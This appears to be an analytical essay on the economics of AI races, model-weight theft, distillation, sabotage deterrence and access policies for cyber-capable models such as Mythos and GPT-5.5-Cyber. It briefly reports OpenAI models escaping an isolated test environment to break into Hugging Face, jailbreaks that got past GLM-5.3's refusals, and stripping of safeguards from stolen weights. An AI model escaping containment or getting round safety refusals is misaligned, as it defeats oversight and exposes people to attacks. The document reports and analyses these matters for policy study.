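Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can affect spending even when they are wrong. Smythe compares current thinking with Europe before 1914, when defence had the advantage but general staffs planned for rapid attack. In 2018, US Cyber Command published a strategy of "persistent action" against adversaries, which Smythe sees as a product of the same bias towards attack. Its supporters could reply that constant contact with rivals' networks gives earlier warning of attacks. But rivals who find American hackers in their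 systems can't easily tell whether they are there to watch for attacks or to prepare one, so they have reason to arm against an attack.

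## AI companies in a race: building, stealing and guarding

A company that wants to lead in AI can build faster, steal from a rival that is ahead, or guard its own work so that others can't catch up by copying it. No published model appears to show AI developers dividing their effort between attack and defence. In models of AI races, developers choose how fast or how carefully to build, but they cannot steal. Majumdar and Chavan and Bono model attacks, but their attacker and defender are separate players.

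### What each activity pays

AI companies benefit from building faster mainly if there is an advantage to finishing first. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) suggest that whoever develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first could gain influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The prize depends on a company's rank in the race, and companies act as if it were large. In 2025, for example, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win.

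Stealing a model is attractive because copying one costs far less than training one. The most valuable target is the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief could get many of the model's abilities without spending the billions of dollars it took to develop, and could run it without the developer's safeguards. But the thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, and would not have the staff to build the next one.

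Guarding benefits an AI company only by preventing theft, and it slows building. Tighter security requires stricter access controls, limits on how researchers handle sensitive data, and a bigger security budget.

Companies can face much larger penalties for stealing than states do. Suppose a stolen model is worth 30 to the thief, an attempt has a 40% chance of success, and the victim has a 30% chance of proving who was responsible. Before any penalty, the attempt is worth 12 on average. If exposed, a company might lose 200 through prosecution, lawsuits and departing customers. That is an average penalty of 60, so the company would end up 48 behind. A state might lose only 10 through diplomatic protests and sanctions, or 3 on average, and would end up 9 ahead. It could then pass the model to its own companies, which would benefit without having taken part in the theft.

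States have stolen valuable technology in other industries. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter, on which the United States had spent more than $50 billion. The hackers broke into less secure suppliers and used that access to reach others. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, expects the best state hackers to give leading AI companies as high a priority as the F-35.

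A company can also break into another without meaning to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 after escaping what the company had called "a highly isolated environment", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The threat of prosecution does little to prevent an attack that nobody at the company ordered.

### RAND's model of a race between two countries

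Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below 50%. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

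Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Own choice and rival's choice | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, rival baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate, rival baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerate, rival accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both get 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

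(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is 20 here. When c is 30, a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline does best by keeping to it too. Both countries keeping to the baseline is then an equilibrium, but so is both accelerating, and they need a way to settle on the better one.

In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the harm, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the second country's acceleration doubled the harm from 30 to 60, accelerating would leave each country with 0, while holding back would still leave the second with 10. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing the assumption about c could change the countries' choices.

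In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose both promise to keep to the baseline, any breach leads both to accelerate for good, and the two paces bring equal benefits in the meantime. A country that breaks the promise makes c certain, since both will still be accelerating when AGI arrives, but it has better odds for only one round. In the example with c at 10, keeping the promise is the better choice as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the next round. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far away, and it works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

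In the model, governments are assumed to set the pace for their companies. Companies that set their own pace are likely to bear a smaller share of the harm from any catastrophe than a government would.

### Races between companies

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known early model of AI developers who choose how much safety to give up for speed. The value of arriving first can lead them to take fewer precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives a version that is easy to work through. In each round, AI teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A careful team moves at speed 1 and pays c for its precautions, while a careless team moves at a higher speed s and pays nothing.

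Suppose there are two teams, b is 10, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Against a careful rival, a team earns 4 a round by being careful and 6 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it earns 3 by being careful and 5 by being careless. A team therefore earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if inspectors catch careless teams and keep their products off the market, being careful earns more against either kind of rival once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three.

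A prize for finishing strengthens the temptation to be careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two careful teams finish together and split the prize. If only one is careless, it finishes first and takes the whole prize. Ignoring earnings along the way, a team would accept up to a 50% chance of a disaster that destroyed the prize, because a 50% chance at all of it is worth the same as a guaranteed half.

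*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why competing AI companies go too fast. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. The paper assumes that companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and that a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all.

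A company in this model accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated catastrophe risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings. κ (kappa) measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at about 7.5% and π at 0.5, which gives about 8.3%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. Under a single rule binding all three companies, a reduction of just 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay. The table shows how long the companies take to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

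| | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan also chose κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, the model can't show that the real contest is that strong. The ranking of the four cases is more useful than the numbers. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with about 91% in the main case.

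In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan expects that it will not slow the race. In the model, requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing harder.

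*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying at Davos in January 2026 that they would slow down if other AI companies did, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The paper models two firms, each of which can permanently stop developing at any time and keep earning from what it has built. If another month of work would raise a firm's later profits by 3% but carries a 2% risk of a disaster that ends both firms, the firm continues. Once the risk passes 3%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too.

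If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the other stopped. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until there is a disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly argues that an agreement to slow down is more tempting to break when the cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy that protects a company from spies could therefore make a pause harder to agree on, unless the company let inspectors confirm that it had stopped.

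People seem to react to their position in a race as well as to the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a two-person AI race game, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The finding suggests that a large lead for one side could make the other reckless, though a game is very different from a company with a board and a safety team.

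### How well companies guard their weights

RAND ranks the security of AI developers on a scale of five levels. Ladish describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | What it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Random attempts by individuals |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced attackers that are not states |
| 4 | Moderately resourced attacks by states |
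| 5 | The best state hackers when they badly want the model |

In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below it. The rating comes from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If both accounts are roughly right, security improved by less than a level in almost three years, while the models became much more valuable to steal. Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities.

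International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers from an outside security firm, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's private code in September as part of security testing. Private code is less valuable than model weights, but it could help a rival build a similar model.

Ladish guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and RAND suggested that some of the research needed for it might take five years. Part of the cost is probably fixed, so it may be a smaller share of today's larger budgets. Spending a third would still be a large disadvantage in a race. If two companies have equal budgets and one spends a third of its budget on security, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40% in a simple contest model.

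The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. This lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any. Ladish points out that most of the names on leaked lists of the NSA's targets never appeared in public reports of break-ins, so victims of state hackers often don't know they were hacked or don't disclose it.

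*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what would do most for AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage. They also wanted public money for protection that companies can't justify commercially. Some of the researchers work for firms that sell AI security, and disclose that they could profit from the advice. But there is also a separate reason for public money, which is that a company can usually go on selling a model at home after a foreign state steals it, while its country may lose a military advantage.

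### Does better protection encourage racing?

The forum post *Hot Take* questions whether stronger security at AI companies is good, because each improvement makes racing more attractive. At one extreme, anyone could steal any model, so nobody would profit from training one and only a philanthropist would pay for it. At the other, theft would be impossible and whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, which would give companies and countries a strong reason to race.

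Theft changes the payoff from losing as well as from winning. Suppose that winning is worth 100, or 30 if the loser steals the model, and that the thief also gains 30. A loser who steals nothing gets nothing. If the chance of theft is 60%, the winner expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 and the loser expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. The two sides compete for the difference, which is 40. In a two-player contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, each spends a quarter of that difference, or 10.

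| | 60% chance of theft | 10% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Winner expects | 58 | 93 |
| Loser expects | 18 | 3 |
| Gap | 40 | 90 |
| Effort on each side | 10 | 22.5 |
| Average result on each side, after effort | 28 | 25.5 |

When both sides improve their security, effort more than doubles and both end up slightly worse off, even though the security takes no resources here and prevents thefts that would have destroyed value. Each side still has good reason to improve its own. If only one does, its average result rises from 28 to about 43 and its rival's falls to about 13. The rival can then raise its result to 25.5 by doing the same.

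In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Theft would have a similar effect if every company immediately stole all its rivals' findings. Real thefts are slower and less complete, and Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals, whose response the model leaves out.

*Hot Take* acknowledges that OpenAI's raising $40 billion is puzzling, because its argument predicts that nobody would invest much in AGI when security is as weak as it is now. The most likely explanation is that theft would harm a company much less than the example assumes. Two American companies have little to fear from each other's hackers, and if a foreign state steals the model, the losing company gains nothing. The winner might also keep most of its customers after a theft, leaving it with 80 rather than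 the 30 assumed in the example. Winning is then worth 88 when the chance of theft is 60% and 98 when it is 10%, so better security raises each company's effort only from 22 to 24.5. The argument applies much more strongly to governments, which would lose most of the military value of a lead if a rival copied the model.

The same numbers help explain why companies stay near level 3. Suppose the company that put a third of its budget into security cut its theft risk from 60% to 10% by doing so. It would have a 40% chance of winning 98, worth 39.2. Without the extra security it would have a 50% chance of winning 88, worth 44, so it does better not to buy it. If the company's country would lose 70 from a theft instead of 20, the country would want the company to buy the security, because a 40% chance of 93 is worth 37.2 and a 50% chance of 58 is worth only 29.

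The most important of several replies to the argument concerns misuse. *Hot Take* sets misuse aside but concedes that it strengthens the case for security. A thief can remove a model's safeguards, as Ladish's research group did for a few hundred dollars with Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. A single theft of a model that could help design biological weapons might do more harm than a somewhat faster race.

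Thieves may also be less careful than developers. Many plans for handling dangerous AI depend on a cautious developer that tests its models and limits what they can do. Ladish argues that anyone willing to steal a model under competitive pressure is unlikely to follow such a plan, and may race ahead with the stolen model.

A secure lead could also give a company time to be cautious. A company 12 months ahead could spend some of that time on testing, but if a rival has a 60% chance of stealing its model, its lead shrinks to about five months on average. Cutting the chance of theft to 10% raises the average to nearly 11 months. The extra time may be valuable, since in Gan's model a year's delay at all three companies reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But the leader has to choose to slow down, and the commercial prize gives it a reason not to.

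Developers can also narrow the gap between winning and losing without theft. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. In the example with good security, if the winner had to pay the loser 25, the gap would fall from 90 to 40 and effort from 22.5 to 10, but each side would end up with 38 on average instead of 28, because agreed sharing wastes less than theft does. Rivals in different countries would find such a promise hard to enforce.

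On balance, the argument supports combining better security with limits on speed. Protecting weights is still worthwhile, because the predicted increase in racing is small for companies and the harm from a stolen model grows as models become more capable.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier never sees the stronger model's weights and needs only an account with the company that sells it. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is cheaper than hacking, and a company that would never risk hacking a competitor may be willing to violate its terms of service.

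On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Anthropic made its own accusations against seven Chinese developers that month. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, it counted more than 151 million exchanges with its model Claude between May and July from over 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent. That is about 470 exchanges per account per day, far more than one person would normally need. Anthropic attributed the largest effort to people linked to Alibaba. It also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of feeding their customers' live conversations into Claude and training on the answers.

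Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. An American official told Reuters that the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

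Better protection of weights does not stop distillation, because the copier uses the same access as a paying customer. A developer can look for suspicious accounts, check who its customers are or make its answers less useful for training, but each measure also inconveniences honest customers. Keeping its best model to itself would be safest, but the company would then earn nothing from selling it.

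Distillation also reduces the reward for racing. In the earlier example, suppose a loser that fails to steal the weights can always distil enough to gain 20 at the winner's expense. The gap between winning and losing then falls from 40 to 24 when the chance of theft is 60%, and from 90 to 54 when it is 10%. Better security that cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 10% still more than doubles each side's effort, from 6 to 13.5. Without distillation, effort would rise from 10 to 22.5.

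### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears losing the race could wreck its rival's project instead of copying it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to hold one another back with this threat. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

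Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would feel threatened if a rival were close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The rival might lose control of it, which would put everyone in danger, or keep control and use it to dominate others. Either way, the state would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would hesitate to start one. They therefore warn against an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they expect that it would typically lead to extreme escalation.

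*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model's training to the destruction of data centres or factories that make AI chips. The precedents it cites are Stuxnet, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage a project they fear, but they are weaker evidence for mutual deterrence, because in each case one side carried out sabotage rather than both sides refraining for fear of it.

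The threat can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military AI often operate identically, so proper monitoring would expose both military and commercial secrets. This makes it difficult for each side to see what the other is building, and a state with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

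Good security weakens the threat of sabotage further. Suppose a project costs 40 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The state will go ahead unless it expects more than a 60% chance of sabotage. If level 5 security cut the chance of a successful cyberattack to 20%, the threat of one would no longer deter the state, and a worried rival would have to accept the project or bomb the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence could lead to military escalation, and that it could become unstable if AI projects became able to resist cyberattacks. A company could therefore alarm a rival government by protecting its weights from thieves, even if it wanted only to protect its business.

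Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there is less to gain from racing, partly because a rival could steal much of the winner's lead. In their revised table of payoffs, a country that races alone gets 3, no more than it would get if neither raced, while its rival gets nothing. If they are right, sabotage would be a dangerous way to prevent a race that neither side should want. But a government that believed a lead would last could still choose to race.

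The political scientist James Fearon disputes the danger that supposedly makes states attack. He argues that AGI would neither enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack, so a country with nuclear weapons could fall far behind in AI without facing invasion. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government convinced that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike even if it was wrong.

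The contributors also disagree about the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects a fast race to make companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and he expects the consequences to get worse as models improve. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, but competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress.

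Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. A state can make the attack likely to fail by protecting or hiding its data centres, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through openness or shared technology. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. A missile strike would leave little doubt about who was responsible, but a state could carry out quieter sabotage without revealing itself. A state might also mistake a failed training run for an attack.

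## AI companies as suppliers of hacking and repair

An AI developer that never hacks anything still influences attack and defence by deciding who can use its models and for what. The strongest models can find software flaws, write exploits for them and fix them. Developers' policies on access to these models range from vetting every customer to publishing the weights for anyone to download.

### One skill with three uses

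To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code and looks for a place where the program uses input without checking it, such as the stated length of a file from an unknown source. The model then writes a file that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it to see if the program crashes. Writing an exploit means turning that crash into something an attacker can use, such as control of the machine. Repairing the flaw means changing the code and testing it with the same file to check that the program no longer crashes. All three tasks depend on understanding how complicated code behaves. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the security skills of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model of April 2026, to its general ability with software.

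The same ability serves attack and repair, so developers limit attacks mainly by making models refuse requests. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 is its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

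OpenAI demonstrated how the versions differ using a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard model refused or offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the live site and successfully tested it on a practice server.

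### What the companies gain

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It charges the same per token for exploit code as for repairs, so pricing gives the company no reason to prefer either. But most of the lawful market is for defence, because almost every large organisation has software to protect and few besides governments can lawfully attack other people's software without permission.

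However, fear of attack increases demand for defence. When a company announces that its model has found thousands of zero-days, it is both warning the public and advertising a product. Discoveries also make better announcements than repairs, because the company can count discoveries within weeks, while repairs depend on engineers outside the company.

Legal risk and concern for their reputation give AI companies reason to be cautious, at least if they run the model on their own computers. These companies can monitor what customers ask for, so the victim of an obvious attack could ask why they didn't stop it. OpenAI makes customers responsible for staying within the use it has approved. That might help the company in court, but it would do little to protect its reputation after a serious attack. A company that has published its model's weights can't monitor or block what people do with their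 own copies.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the company that the software industry needed time to prepare. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

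The partners search their own software and fix what they find. Anthropic also runs the model on open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and reports flaws to them privately. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the model searched more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install the patches.

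Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, which includes its profit margin, and they introduce large customers to the product. The developer jyn, whose essay *a year to fix security* praises the project, notes that Anthropic went on to sell it as a product after the initial funding. The split also favours discovery over repair. The $4 million would pay 20 engineers for one year at $200,000 each, while the $100 million pays for a model that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

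*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious reported flaws. An article reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

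Organisations with their own engineers did far better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access to a model is therefore much more useful to an organisation that can act on what the model finds.

### OpenAI's trusted access

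In May, OpenAI let security workers apply for a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users could use it to analyse malicious software and test patches, but it still refused to help steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group of organisations that protect critical infrastructure received GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised break-in tests. They had to pass stricter identity checks and accept monitoring for misuse.

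OpenAI has since moved the scheme into a product range called Daybreak. By late November 2026 it had the levels below.

| Level | Who can apply | Main use | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Code review, patching and general defence | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Checking reported flaws, studying malicious software, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models |
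| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised break-in tests and research on flaws | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | The same, with extra security checks | GPT-6 Cyber |

Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access. OpenAI leaves the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. As a result, many ordinary defenders use the permissive version of an older model.

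Customers generally pay for their own use, though OpenAI offers selected open-source maintainers credits and a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Its May announcement did not include the total number of repairs. Anthropic's count of unpatched flaws is embarrassing, but it helps outsiders judge the project.

### How far ahead are the restricted models?

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models.

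Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories as part of the project. The model found roughly 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*, Cloudflare's security chief said that earlier models had found similar individual bugs but failed to combine them into complete attacks. Mythos Preview could join several minor flaws into one exploit and run it to prove that it worked. Cloudflare's experience partly supports Schneier on finding bugs but contradicts the idea that the model was nothing new.

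Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this progress both to better models and to large improvements in how its engineers directed the models and filtered their results, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

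Hacktron AI, the security firm whose researchers reached OpenAI's private code, tried to isolate the model's contribution. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the same testing software and had each look for 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already patched. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, came narrowly behind the best closed ones. The gap may be wider for browsers and operating systems, which are different kinds of target and are where Mythos is strongest.

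Tests by the Chinese company Z.ai support the same conclusion. On 14 August 2026, it published results for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

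The two models were equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting them. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore limited access to attack skills more than to bug-finding, which is roughly what a policy that favours defenders should aim for.

The closed models have improved since then. OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Cyber, and in November Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security described as better at finding bugs. The lead among closed models can also change quickly. Six weeks after the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out, an updated version outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios.

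### What a head start is worth

Majumdar and Chavan's model, in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds, can show why it matters who gets a better AI model first. As before, m is the rate of finding and removing flaws before an attack, and μ is the rate of repair after a break-in. The defender can raise m through automated or human testing, whichever costs less per extra unit, and raise μ through incident response.

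The attacker then chooses how hard to search. Searching harder makes it more likely to find the flaw first, but it pays for the search whether it wins or loses. When it chooses the most profitable amount, the chance of a break-in is

1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ = vr/c,

or zero once mμ reaches θ. As before, v is the attacker's gain, r its search productivity and c its search cost. AI that makes searching cheaper for attackers lowers c and so raises θ, the level of defence needed to deter them.

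In the researchers' illustrative example, both defensive rates, m and μ, start at 1. Raising m by 1 costs the defender 0.6, and raising μ by 1 costs 1.2. The attacker gains 4 for each unit of time inside, and the defender loses 8. A unit of search initially costs the attacker c = 1. A new AI model then cuts the cost of searching to a quarter for whoever has it, so c falls to 0.25 if the attacker has the model, and the defender's cost of raising m falls to 0.15 if the defender has it. The table gives the defender's best response in each case.

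| Who has the new model | m | μ | Chance of a break-in | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Defender only | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Attacker only | 1.2 | 2.3 | 58% | 3.71 |
| Both | 11.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Both, but m can't rise above 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 38% | 3.08 |

A head start with the new model cuts the defender's costs by more than two thirds. If only the attacker has the model, deterrence would cost 4.99, so the defender accepts some break-ins and spends most of its money on ending them quickly. In this case, which Majumdar and Chavan also report, a defender that couldn't improve its response would suffer break-ins just as often, but each would last more than twice as long.

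When both sides have the model, deterrence still works, but only if the defender removes flaws four times as fast as before. The last row shows what happens if AI speeds up the search for flaws but people can't write and install patches any faster. Reporting a flaw doesn't raise m until the patch is installed. Free access to a model that finds flaws therefore gives much less protection than in the fourth row unless repairs speed up too.

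The figures are illustrative. In the model, both sides search for a single flaw and the defender bears the whole loss. A supplier of widely used software bears only part of the loss, so it would spend less than the table shows.

### How long the lead lasts

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity.

| Source | Date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
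| Lyptus Research | Spring 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed ones. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and took GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Lee and Barry's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap grew after July, because they and AISI used different tests.

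Attackers can make up for some of the lag by spending more. Lyptus measured how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also found that the length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress. If open models respond to extra spending in the same way, a well-funded attacker doesn't have to wait six months for a better one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

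Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after announcing it, less than five months after Glasswing began. Until then, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws but not to get most of them fixed, given Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix.

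Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is plausible. The non-profit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

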